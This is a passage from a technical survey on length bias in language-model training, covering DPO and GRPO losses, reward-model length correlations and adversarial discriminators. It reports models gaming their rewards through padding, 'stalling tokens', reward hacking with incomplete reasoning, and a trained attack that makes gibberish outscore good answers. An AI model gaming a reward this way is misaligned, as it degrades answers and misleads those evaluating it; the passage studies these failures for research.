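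Growth is usually more modest. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 in one with 8 billion. The paper cautions against treating all of this growth as bias, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Correcting for length by dividing it out can also hurt performance. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that doing so in a variant of DPO significantly lowered performance on the MT-Bench and ArenaHard benchmarks.

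The labels can also affect length while the loss stays the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two DPO models, one trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o and the other on pairs labelled according to the size of the model that wrote each answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote outputs about 200 characters longer. The authors suspect that GPT-4o's known preference for long answers is responsible.

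Responses can grow longer under DPO partly because of the way its loss sums over tokens and partly because the labels favour long answers. In the second case, the policy learns the same shortcut a reward model would, but directly from the labels, since DPO has no separate reward model.

### When the task rewards more or fewer words

In maths and coding, a program can often check the final answer, so training needs no learned score. Length can still rise because working through more steps produces correct answers more often. The reward then correlates positively with length, and the added length is useful.

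Nohara and colleagues looked for the point at which extra response length stops being useful. They trained each of three models with different length penalties under otherwise matched conditions, which produced policies with a wide range of average lengths. On most benchmarks, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalised policy averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right, while the policy without a penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and got 19.5%. For another of the models, raising the evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left the pattern intact, so truncation doesn't seem to explain it.

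The length at which accuracy peaks depends on the difficulty of the questions. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, two of the three models kept improving over the whole range of lengths, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. Even where accuracy fell as length grew, the most common answer among many samples was right more often, though individual samples varied more widely around it. A user who takes a majority vote may therefore want longer answers than one who asks once, so it is difficult to call any particular length excessive.

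Training data can make answers longer or shorter. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train a vision-language model on one set of science questions, its answers became much shorter. The answers grew when the researchers added a set of harder maths questions, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning that the maths requires.

Accuracy rewards can also shorten explanations. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to decide whether posts broke a policy. When the reward depended on whether the final label was correct, the model's explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained almost no text before "True" or "False". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but largely because shorter explanations contained fewer claims to check.

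A reward for the label doesn't constrain the explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker of final answers gives the same reward to careful deduction and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Training therefore doesn't protect the explanation, but this doesn't account for why it gets shorter, since the reward doesn't favour short explanations either. One possibility is that the extra words made the label slightly less reliable. Another is that the loss may have shortened the explanations. The Meta team adopted sequence-level normalisation from GSPO to reduce length bias, but Liu, Yin and colleagues associate GSPO's loss with shrinking answers. The Meta team's report doesn't separate the two possibilities.

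Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had a similar problem with a different loss in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, where they trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Reinforcement learning alone, using DAPO, led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so they first fine-tuned the model on examples of complete reasoning. Whether a shorter explanation is a failure depends on how it is used. It saves money in a filter that uses only the label, but it leaves a moderator handling an appeal without the reasons for the decision.

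### Telling the causes apart

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but accuracy stays flat. This is sensible advice when a program checks the answers. With a learned score, the same pattern could also arise because the score rewards padding, and Dr. GRPO would not remove that incentive.

To separate the score's effect on length from the loss's, one can run the padding test on the score, or hold the score fixed and change the loss. *One Bias After Another* (2026) runs the padding test, using a model to rewrite maths solutions to at least two or three times their length with the same final answer. One reward model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For another, from AllenAI, the rate fell from 81.2% with concise correct solutions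 to 56.2% with verbose ones. The rewriting prompt also asks for more explanation, so the test changes more than length, but no policy update can have caused these differences.

The second approach could use *λ-GRPO* (2025), whose exponent gives long answers more weight when positive and less when negative. The method normally learns the exponent during training, but an experimenter could fix it at several values while keeping the score the same. If answer length changes with the exponent, the loss is at least part of the cause.

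A simpler test is to shuffle the scores among answers to the same prompt, which breaks any link between score and length. Any growth in length that remains must have another cause. But if growth stops, that doesn't prove the score caused it, because the effect of the division in GRPO also depends on differences between right and wrong answers, and shuffling removes those too.

| Cause | Observation that points to it | Experiment that separates it from a score that favours length |
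|---|---|---|
| Rewards of one sign, summed over steps | Positive rewards prolong episodes and negative ones shorten them | Replace the discriminator's output with a constant and see whether the trend remains |
| Loss divided by answer length | Wrong answers lengthen more than right ones | Keep the score and replace the divisor with a constant |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Answers lengthen with no separate score, sometimes beyond any in the data | Keep the pairs and labels, and change only how the loss sums over tokens |
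| Useful long reasoning | Accuracy on checked answers rises with length | Train with several length limits and compare accuracy |
| Accuracy reward that ignores explanations | Explanations shrink while labels stay accurate | Keep the loss and add a reward for the quality of the explanation |

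## Length in reward models trained on preferences

People comparing two answers choose the longer one only slightly more often, but the scores of reward models trained on those choices can still correlate strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues measured both effects in 2023. Researchers had already noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. The study's reward models used Llama-7B, which is small and dated, but later work still builds on its results.

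### Three datasets from 2023

"A Long Way to Go" fitted one reward model to each of three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for something unhelpful, so the dataset contains no human judgements.

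| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in the data (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs in which the reward model picks the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels. The seven-billion-parameter reward model, which is given the full text of both answers, is less than six percentage points more accurate. Using the larger Llama-2 13B raises accuracy only marginally.

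PPO lengthened RLCD answers from an average of 59 tokens to 94 and more than doubled the length of WebGPT answers. For example, when asked a WebGPT question about why adults don't roll out of bed, the policy gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO, it added that moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable, that falling is dangerous, that some people choose to lie still and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night, and it concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

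Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO on those scores did not lengthen answers. They suggest that short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. So whether a reward model favours long or short answers depends on the preferences it was trained on. For general helpfulness, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also found that its standard reward model usually gave longer answers higher scores.

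### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong correlation

The difference between 55.7% and 0.72 arises partly because they measure different things. The 55.7% measures how well length predicts the labels, while the 0.72 measures how much of the variation in the score is associated with length. A reward model that learned only length would give scores that rose in step with length, but it would still match only 55.7% of the labels.

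A rough calculation shows how much correlation to expect. Suppose that each label records the sign of a hidden margin m, the amount by which one answer is better than the other in the labeller's eyes. Let L be the difference in length and s the difference in score, and suppose that all three are jointly normal with mean zero. Two such quantities with correlation r have the same sign with probability

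1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For WebGPT, the 55.7% agreement between length and label then implies a correlation of 0.18 between L and m, and the reward model's 61.5% accuracy implies 0.35 between s and m. If s is the best prediction of m from everything the reward model can detect, including length, then its errors are uncorrelated with length and

corr(L, s) = corr(L, m) / corr(s, m) = 0.18 / 0.35 ≈ 0.5.

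The same steps also give about 0.5 for Stack and for RLCD. So even a reward model that weighted length only by how well it predicts preferences would have a correlation with length high enough to lengthen answers considerably. The measured correlation is close to this for Stack, at 0.55, and well above it for WebGPT and RLCD. The comparison is rough because the measured correlations come from sets of eight answers that one model generated for the same prompt. These answers may differ less in content than the pairs in the data, so length would account for a larger share of the variation.

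Singhal and colleagues examined individual training pairs to find out why reward models rely on length. They trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded its confidence in every pair, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. They dropped the first epoch as too noisy and averaged the other four. A large positive average marks an "easy" pair, which the model gets right by a wide margin, and a large negative average marks a pair it gets wrong by a wide margin.

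Most pairs had an average confidence near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. When the researchers grouped the pairs by confidence, they found that the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in the easy pairs and the shorter one in the pairs that the model got confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset with the highest correlation.

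A small set of easy, length-biased pairs may have a disproportionate effect on training. The form of the loss makes this plausible. At the start of training, every pair has a margin near zero, so each pushes the weights about equally hard, and a feature gains weight in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected answers. The reasons for preferring an answer vary from pair to pair (a correct date here, a clearer example there), and many are hard to detect. Length is present in every pair and easy to detect, so even a slight average difference in length adds up across pairs.

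The confidence plot alone can't show that the easy, high-confidence pairs cause the reliance on length, because any reward model that relied on length would produce the same plot, whatever the cause. Retraining on selected pairs is a better test, and the results are mixed. Training only on low-confidence pairs, about half of the data, reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three. Even balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers left a correlation of 0.62 on RLCD. The easy pairs therefore seem to be one of several sources of the reliance on length.

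### How much of the gain in reward comes from length

PPO raised the mean score on all three datasets. To find out how much of the rise came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each bucket. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

NRG = Σ n_b · (R_after,b − R_before,b) / Σ n_b,

where R is the mean score in bucket b and n_b counts the answers in it, before and after training together. Here is an invented case with 100 answers on each side.

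| Length in tokens | Answers before | Answers after | Mean score before | Mean score after | Gain within the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 | 60 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 120–139 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 140–159 | 10 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The mean score over all answers rises from 0.25 to 0.80, a gain of 0.55. The non-length gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0) / 200 = 0.10, or 18% of the total. The other 0.45 comes from answers moving into longer buckets, where scores were already higher.

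The total gains in the real runs were similar, at 0.82 on WebGPT, 0.89 on Stack and 0.94 on RLCD. The share of the gain that didn't depend on length was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in score came from longer answers.

The 2.0% figure rests on limited data. The comparison needs answers from before and after PPO in the same length bucket, and PPO lengthened WebGPT answers so much that few buckets had both. A run with a stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter, so more buckets had both, and the share was 15.1%. That is still small, so the conclusion holds, but the exact percentage may not be reliable.

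Stack differs partly because its answers could not get much longer. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length, which would fit the lower correlation on that dataset.

A gain in reward score that is independent of length does not show that the answers are more useful. In one Stack question, a user asks how to detect that someone has unplugged the power cord on Symbian, an old phone system. The model answered with a list of links before PPO, and with a bold heading, a code fragment and advice about Android afterwards. A reward model could easily score the later answer higher than another of the same length, even if it were no more useful to the person who asked.

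The measure can also err in the opposite direction. If an answer improves because the policy adds a useful explanation, it moves to a longer bucket, and the calculation attributes the improvement to length. Another WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and added a long explanation. Non-length reward gain therefore shows how the score rose, but it doesn't measure how much of the added length was padding.

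### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5, a 156-token answer gets 1, and a 312-token answer gets 0. The target was 250 tokens for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward measures only length, not quality, but the KL penalty still keeps the policy near the model it started from.

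Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models chose between each policy's answers and the starting policy's on 500 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, with the mean length of its answers in brackets.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
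| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the reward model in every comparison. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about two points, so differences of one or two points could be noise. On WebGPT, the reward model's policy wrote answers about twice as long as the length reward's policy, a difference of 112 tokens per answer, for a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

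The bottom row of the table suggests that the win rates don't come only from the judge preferring longer answers. On RLCD, the longest of eight samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. The same pattern appears on WebGPT. A judge going by length alone would have preferred the longest-of-eight samples on both datasets. On Stack, all four methods produced similar lengths and win rates, so a preference for length could still explain the results there.

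Something besides length must have improved under the length reward on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive text is improbable under the starting policy and therefore heavily penalized, so writing a fuller description may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. The weaker results without the penalty support this explanation. Another possibility is that the longest of eight samples is often a rambling one, so choosing it selects for bad answers, whereas PPO changes what the policy typically writes. The paper's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

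The evidence supports the claim that, on these datasets and according to this judge, the policy learned nothing measurable from the reward models beyond what it could have learned from a target length and a KL penalty. It does not show that RLHF only makes answers longer, as is sometimes claimed, because the longest samples did so badly.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer preference data favor longer answers about as weakly as older data do. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers are slightly longer on average than rejected ones, but length alone can't separate the two. The WebGPT results show why even a slight preference for length in the data is a concern.

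In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on dialogues from Anthropic in which the longer answer is preferred in 58% of pairs. They used two base models from 2024 and measured accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was.

| Base model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
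|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, the Gemma-based reward model agreed with them slightly less than half the time. Its overall accuracy was still 66%, because people preferred the longer answer in most pairs. Some of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pairs could be legitimate, since long answers may tend to win when they contain much more of what the reader needed, which would make those pairs easier to judge on content too. But accuracy below one half is hard to explain that way, because a reward model that ignored length and could judge content at all should still beat chance.

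Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve of score against length by training a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly.

A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with GRPO on an ordinary reward model wrote answers averaging 1,285 characters, or roughly 300 tokens. Taken alone, the flat part of the curve would mean that a policy gains nothing by going beyond 100 tokens. One likely reason the answers were longer is that the curve pools answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. With a reward model corrected for length and the same set-up otherwise, answers averaged 999 characters, so the difference comes from the score.

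*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) also reports that reward models give longer answers higher scores across several datasets and base models. The two papers share several authors, so they don't confirm the finding independently. Cai and colleagues also report that models trained on preferences often fail to follow explicit length limits. Adding length instructions to ordinary Bradley–Terry training quickly fixed this, but the reward models then overfitted to length and judged content less well.

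Not all leading public reward models still favour long answers. Length significantly affected the scores of all five reward models in the padding test from *One Bias After Another*. The older DeBERTa-based model favoured long answers, but several newer ones near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard gave verbose solutions lower scores. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the paper concludes that such efforts can overcorrect, so that a concise wrong answer scores higher than a wordy correct one. Training a policy on such a score could reward shorter answers even when they omit something the reader needs.

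The 2023 correlation of 0.7 between length and reward therefore does not hold for reward models in general. Models trained in the ordinary way on unfiltered preferences still favor longer responses, but heavy filtering can reverse this bias.

### Scores for reasoning steps

*CoLD* (2025) compares individual reasoning steps with longer, logically equivalent versions and finds that process reward models consistently score the longer versions higher.

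Wang and colleagues describe a related behaviour in which reasoning models repeat thoughts and go through pointless rounds of self-correction that look like careful work. They call this output "stalling tokens" and expect it especially where the reward model favours dense logical steps. Their survey does not measure how much of the reasoning length comes from stalling tokens.

### Judges that write a critique

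A reward model can also be a language model that explains its verdict before giving it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained such a judge for creative writing in Chinese. It receives two texts, writes down the principles that matter for the task, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, the program picks a reference at random from a group of the policy's answers. Every other answer in the group earns 1 if the judge scores it higher than the reference and −1 if not.

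The paper compared the judge with an ordinary reward model that outputs one number, starting both runs from Qwen3-32B-Base. On a test set of writing tasks, responses averaged 1,872 in length with the ordinary reward model and 1,292 with the judge (the paper doesn't state the unit). A model fine-tuned on demonstrations averaged 1,251.

The team also measured how much of each answer was redundant explanation, such as a passage after a story that praises the story for meeting the user's requirements. This averaged 417 units with the ordinary reward model and 58 with the judge. The difference of 359 is about 62% of the 580-unit gap in length between the two runs, so most of the extra length was commentary on the writing, which a reader who asked for a story doesn't need.

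The judge may not account for the whole difference in length. The run with the ordinary reward model used GRPO, while the run with the judge used a new algorithm, BRPO, and the choice of loss can change length by itself. The ordinary reward model was also trained on 200,000 preference pairs, and the judge on about 10,000 writing pairs selected for quality. Finally, the run with the ordinary reward model degenerated early into partly unreadable text, so its mean length may not reflect the length of normal answers.

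In this comparison, accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict which score would hold up under optimisation. The ordinary reward model was more accurate, by 64.7% to 57.5% on cultural and creative writing and by 62.8% to 54.8% on everyday texts. But the policy trained on it scored 2.83, against 3.84 for the other policy, on a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues had fitted for evaluation and that agreed well with human ratings.

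Judges that reason in words can also favor longer responses. In the GRPO runs by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model over the shared starting model in 72.7% of comparisons, but in only 58.8% after a statistical adjustment for length. If GPT-4 had supplied the reward, the policy could probably have increased it by writing longer responses.

### Long texts with low scores

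*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is an exception to the pattern of scores rising with every added token. Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained a language model to write nonsense that a reward model scores highly. The attacking model writes an answer, a fixed table replaces each token with a different one, and the reward model scores the result. GRPO then trains the attacking model on these scores, with no KL penalty.

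The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading public reward model and one of the five in *One Bias After Another*. In one version of the attack, the nonsense averaged a score of 33.6, while GPT-5's reference answers averaged 17.5. Sequences of 2,048 random tokens, the maximum length, averaged only −3.4, so length alone evidently isn't enough to get a high score from this model.

Zhang and colleagues then truncated the successful nonsense at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions had negative scores. The scores of longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values and were only about 7 at 1,792 tokens. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the score sharply, to more than 30.

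The score doesn't rise steadily with length here, so a straight line would fit these points badly. But the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary answers, because training rewarded the attacker only for complete texts and the first half didn't need to score well on its own. The position of the final tokens may also matter. Reward models of this type compute the score from their internal state at the last token, so cutting a text short changes the ending as well as the length. Adding the same number of neutral tokens in the middle would help separate these effects.

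The result shows that a low correlation between score and length offers limited protection. Even if a designer removed all length bias from this reward model, a policy free to move far from normal language could still find worthless text that the reward model scores above a good answer.

### When readers want more

A preference for length is sometimes justified, although all of these measurements treat it as suspect. Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length. They note that people often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for a long answer. If so, the correlation between reward and length should be somewhat above zero on such tasks, and forcing it to zero would remove part of what readers want.

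The right length also depends on the reader. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) compares preference pairs for different kinds of user and finds that preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same length over the whole dataset, but that the preferred answers were clearly longer for professors of AI. The paper suggests this reflects an assumption that professors want every available detail. GPT-4 supplied the reasoning behind these preferences, so the data may reflect a stereotype of professors rather than what they would choose.

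A dataset can be balanced overall while one group of readers favours long answers and another favours short ones. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking can only learn to favour a length in between. For a question about stale bread, an answer of that length will be too long for a person who wants to know why bread goes stale and too short for a baker who wants to prevent it.

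## What refitting the discriminator changes and what it does not

A frozen discriminator gives an extra token the same value throughout training, however long the policy's answers become. Refitting recalculates that value from the policy's recent answers. Once those answers are longer than the demonstrations, extra tokens lower the score.

### How refitting reverses the slope

Suppose that length is the discriminator's only feature, and that lengths follow normal distributions with the same variance v among the demonstrations and among the policy's answers. The best discriminator's log-odds, log(D*/(1 − D*)), equal log(q_demo/q_policy). The squared terms in the two normal densities cancel, leaving a straight line in length with slope

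(m_demo − m_policy) / v,

where m_demo and m_policy are the mean lengths. The table below gives this slope for demonstrations that average 532 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, so that v is 40,000.

| Policy's mean length | Slope per token | Reward log D for a 400-token answer | Reward log D for a 900-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.0033 | −0.81 | −0.21 |
| 532 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
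| 900 | −0.0092 | −0.05 | −1.86 |

When the policy averages 400 tokens, the 900-token answer earns about 0.6 more than the 400-token one. When the policy averages 900 tokens, the same long answer earns 1.8 less than the short one, so the incentive changes from writing longer answers to returning to the demonstrators' length.

A discriminator fitted when the policy averaged 400 tokens and then frozen would keep its slope of +0.0033, so it would continue to reward longer answers. By the time the policy averaged 900 tokens, the discriminator would score a random demonstration above a random policy answer only about 10% of the time.

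When the policy's average length is 532 tokens, the slope is zero, so the score pushes answers back toward that length only after the average has moved. If the policy's lengths and the demonstrations' lengths have different spreads, the score also has a squared term. For example, if the policy averages 532 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, an answer 200 tokens longer or shorter than the mean has log-odds 1.5 higher than an answer of exactly 532 tokens, because the demonstrations vary more in length than the policy's answers do. With a standard deviation of 300, the same answer's log-odds are 0.28 lower than those of a 532-token answer. Refitting therefore pushes the policy toward the demonstrations' spread of lengths as well as their average.

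PARED's discriminator has eight features, but the condition for a chance-level discriminator is similar. If every weight is zero, D is ½ for every answer. The fitting objective then changes with the weight on an input f at the rate

½ · (E_demonstrations[f] − E_policy[f]).

If the policy and the demonstrators have the same average for every input, no small change in the weights improves the objective, and because the objective is concave, no large change does either. The inputs include squares and pairwise products, so the policy has to match the demonstrators' mean length, mean squared length, and average product of length with each of the other seven features.

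### PARED's matched runs

Wiliński and colleagues trained the same supervised fine-tuned policy with a frozen discriminator and with a refitted one, with length among the features in both runs. In the refitted run, answers grew from an average of 553 tokens to 648, and the AUC ended close to chance, at 0.546 and 0.533 for the two audiences. In the frozen run, answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, the AUC fell to 0.076, and the score rose almost in step with length. The distance between the policy's lengths and the demonstrations' lengths, in units of 2,048 tokens, was 0.085 and 0.065 in the refitted run, compared with 0.463 and 0.482 in the frozen one.

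A judge model compared both policies with Instruct, the model before fine-tuning on the demonstrations. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the refitted discriminator won 85.8% of these comparisons, and the policy trained with the frozen discriminator won 58.1%. When the two were compared directly, the first policy won 84.2%. The fine-tuned policy from which both runs started had won 79.0% against Instruct, so training on the frozen discriminator undid much of the gain from fine-tuning.

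The judge evidently didn't reward length without limit, or the frozen run would have done better. A milder preference for longer answers could still explain part of the refitted run's gain from 79.0% to 85.8%, since that run's answers grew by 95 tokens on average.

Refitting limited the policy's drift away from the demonstrations but didn't prevent it. The length distance, averaged over the two audiences, rose fivefold, from 0.0151 at the start to 0.0752, and the distance over all the features together rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The near-chance AUC does not reflect the rise in length distance.

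The reason for the remaining growth is unclear. Longer answers may have received higher helpfulness ratings, which would lengthen answers even with no weight on length itself. GRPO's division of the loss by answer length could also have contributed, as could the delay before new answers affect the discriminator. The delay exists only in the refitted run, but the other two causes could operate in both, so comparing the runs doesn't show how much each contributed.

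### Co-trained discriminators in other work

The same contrast appears with a discriminator that has no separate length feature. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model using only the teacher's text. The discriminator is a language model that processes the prompt and the whole answer. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, with the teacher's answer always marked as preferred. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

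In the version with a frozen discriminator, the researchers fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, fitted a discriminator to the student's outputs for two epochs, and then trained the student against that fixed discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, near the cap of 1,536. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps and showed no sign of reward hacking.

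This comparison is less closely matched than PARED's, because the two discriminators were also trained differently before the student began to optimise against them. But it shows that a discriminator can learn the same shortcut from the text alone, which answers the objection that PARED's frozen run failed only because the researchers gave the discriminator a length count.

The co-trained students nevertheless wrote longer answers than their teacher. The table gives mean lengths in tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on the paper's four test sets.

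| Test set | Teacher | Student before training | Student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | Student trained with GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 329 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Dolly | 149 | 220 | 152 | 225 |
| SelfInst | 189 | 259 | 182 | 289 |
| Vicuna | 379 | 502 | 398 | 512 |

All five students exceeded the teacher's average response length on all four sets. Ye and colleagues say GAD keeps the original model's length distribution. That is roughly true on Dolly and Vicuna, but on LMSYS, the source of the training prompts, this student's responses became much longer than both the original model's and the teacher's. Supervised fine-tuning alone matched the teacher's length more closely, as it also did in PARED.

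These lengths may understate the drift, because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score only among those whose answers stayed within an acceptable length. However, the instructions to GPT-4o list "level of detail" among the things to rate, which could favour longer answers within that range. Human annotators preferred GAD's answers to the fine-tuned student's in most comparisons, so at least some of the extra text may have been useful.

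Refitting alone evidently didn't stop the discriminator from exploiting length in VARL, a method that combines a continuously retrained discriminator with a program that checks correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), who present VARL in *Right in the Right Way*, warn that a discriminator trained on raw text can fix on any statistical difference between human and model outputs, including verbosity, and that this can destabilise the policy's training. Wiliński and colleagues summarise VARL's story-writing results in stronger terms in the first version of the PARED paper. They say that discriminators given the raw stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those given summaries of the stories trained more steadily.

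RARO, a 2025 method, also trains a policy and a critic together, using pairs of expert and policy answers and no program to check the result. Joint training was therefore common by the time of PARED, but few runs isolate its effect on length.

### Lag, buffers and step size

The example with normal distributions also shows when refitting should be stable. If the score is the log-odds, its covariance with length is the slope times the variance, which equals m_demo − m_policy. If each round of training reweights the policy by the exponential of h times the score, the mean length moves by h times its current distance from the demonstrators' mean.

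With h = 0.1, a policy at 900 tokens goes to 863, then 830, and approaches 532 smoothly. With h = 1.5, it goes from 900 to 348, then 624, then 486, overshooting by less each time. Above h = 2, it overshoots by more each time.

Lag lowers this limit on h, because a score fitted to old answers keeps pushing length in the old direction after the policy has reached the right length. If the discriminator reflects the policy as it was one round ago, overshoots start to grow once h passes 1. At a lag of ten rounds, they start to grow once h passes about 0.15.

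PARED's buffer introduces a lag of this kind. It covers 30 steps and multiplies an answer's weight by 0.9 for each step of age, so the weighted average age of its answers is about eight steps. Wiliński and colleagues nevertheless observed no instability in their refitted runs. Small updates would explain this, because if the policy changes little in eight steps, its answers from eight steps ago are still similar to its current ones.

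PARED keeps half the fitting weight on the original data, so the policy's answer length can settle above the demonstrators'. Suppose a discriminator with only a linear length term is fitted half on the starting policy's answers, which average 400 tokens, and half on the current policy's. Its slope reaches zero when the mean of the two averages equals the demonstrators' 532, which requires the current policy to average 664. The effect should be small in PARED's matched runs, since the fine-tuned policy already wrote answers of about the right length.

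A buffer can also make training steadier. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, with GAD as the baseline. Standard GAD updates its discriminator only on the newest answers. The researchers replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool covering the last 16 steps, while the student still trained only on fresh answers. Because the pool keeps dropping older comparisons, it can't indefinitely keep training from settling where the student matches the teacher, as a permanent share of old data can.

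In an example with two kinds of answer, A and B, the teacher writes A 80% of the time and the current student writes it 20% of the time. The best discriminator fitted to fresh answers then scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the student answers in the batch come instead from a pool of recent students who wrote A half the time, the lead falls to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the score depends less on one snapshot of the student.

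The pool also preserves information about faults that have become rare. Once a student stops rambling, a discriminator trained only on fresh answers has few rambling examples to learn from, so the penalty on rambling can fade until the student starts rambling again. But pooling also adds bias, because the pooled score no longer describes the current student exactly. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling reduces the error in the score only if it lowers the variance by more than the squared bias it adds.

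The discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it ranked the teacher's answer above the student's newest one, was measured just before each of 748 updates in one run. Under standard GAD, accuracy fell below one half six times, with a low of 0.414. With the pool, it did so once, at 0.461. These dips are a smaller version of the frozen discriminator's failure, and later updates corrected them. Judged quality improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the student and the judge.

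Another difficulty arises when the discriminator can barely tell the model's answers from the demonstrations, because its scores for answers to the same prompt are then nearly equal. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) uses a toy problem to show that noise easily changes the order of answers once their rewards are too close together.

GAD's version of GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so four answers with scores of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get practically the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If scores happen to rise or fall slightly with length, the resulting update can therefore be of normal size, and answer length may wander near the resting point.

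Refitting also depends on the discriminator being good enough at the start and having enough data later. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, the student hardly improved on its fine-tuned starting point. In PARED runs without length and with only 100 demonstrations, the policy trained with a frozen discriminator beat its starting point in 61.0% of comparisons, while the policy trained with a refitted one did so in 51.9%. Wiliński and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a noisy buffer.

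### Whether refitting makes length a proper target

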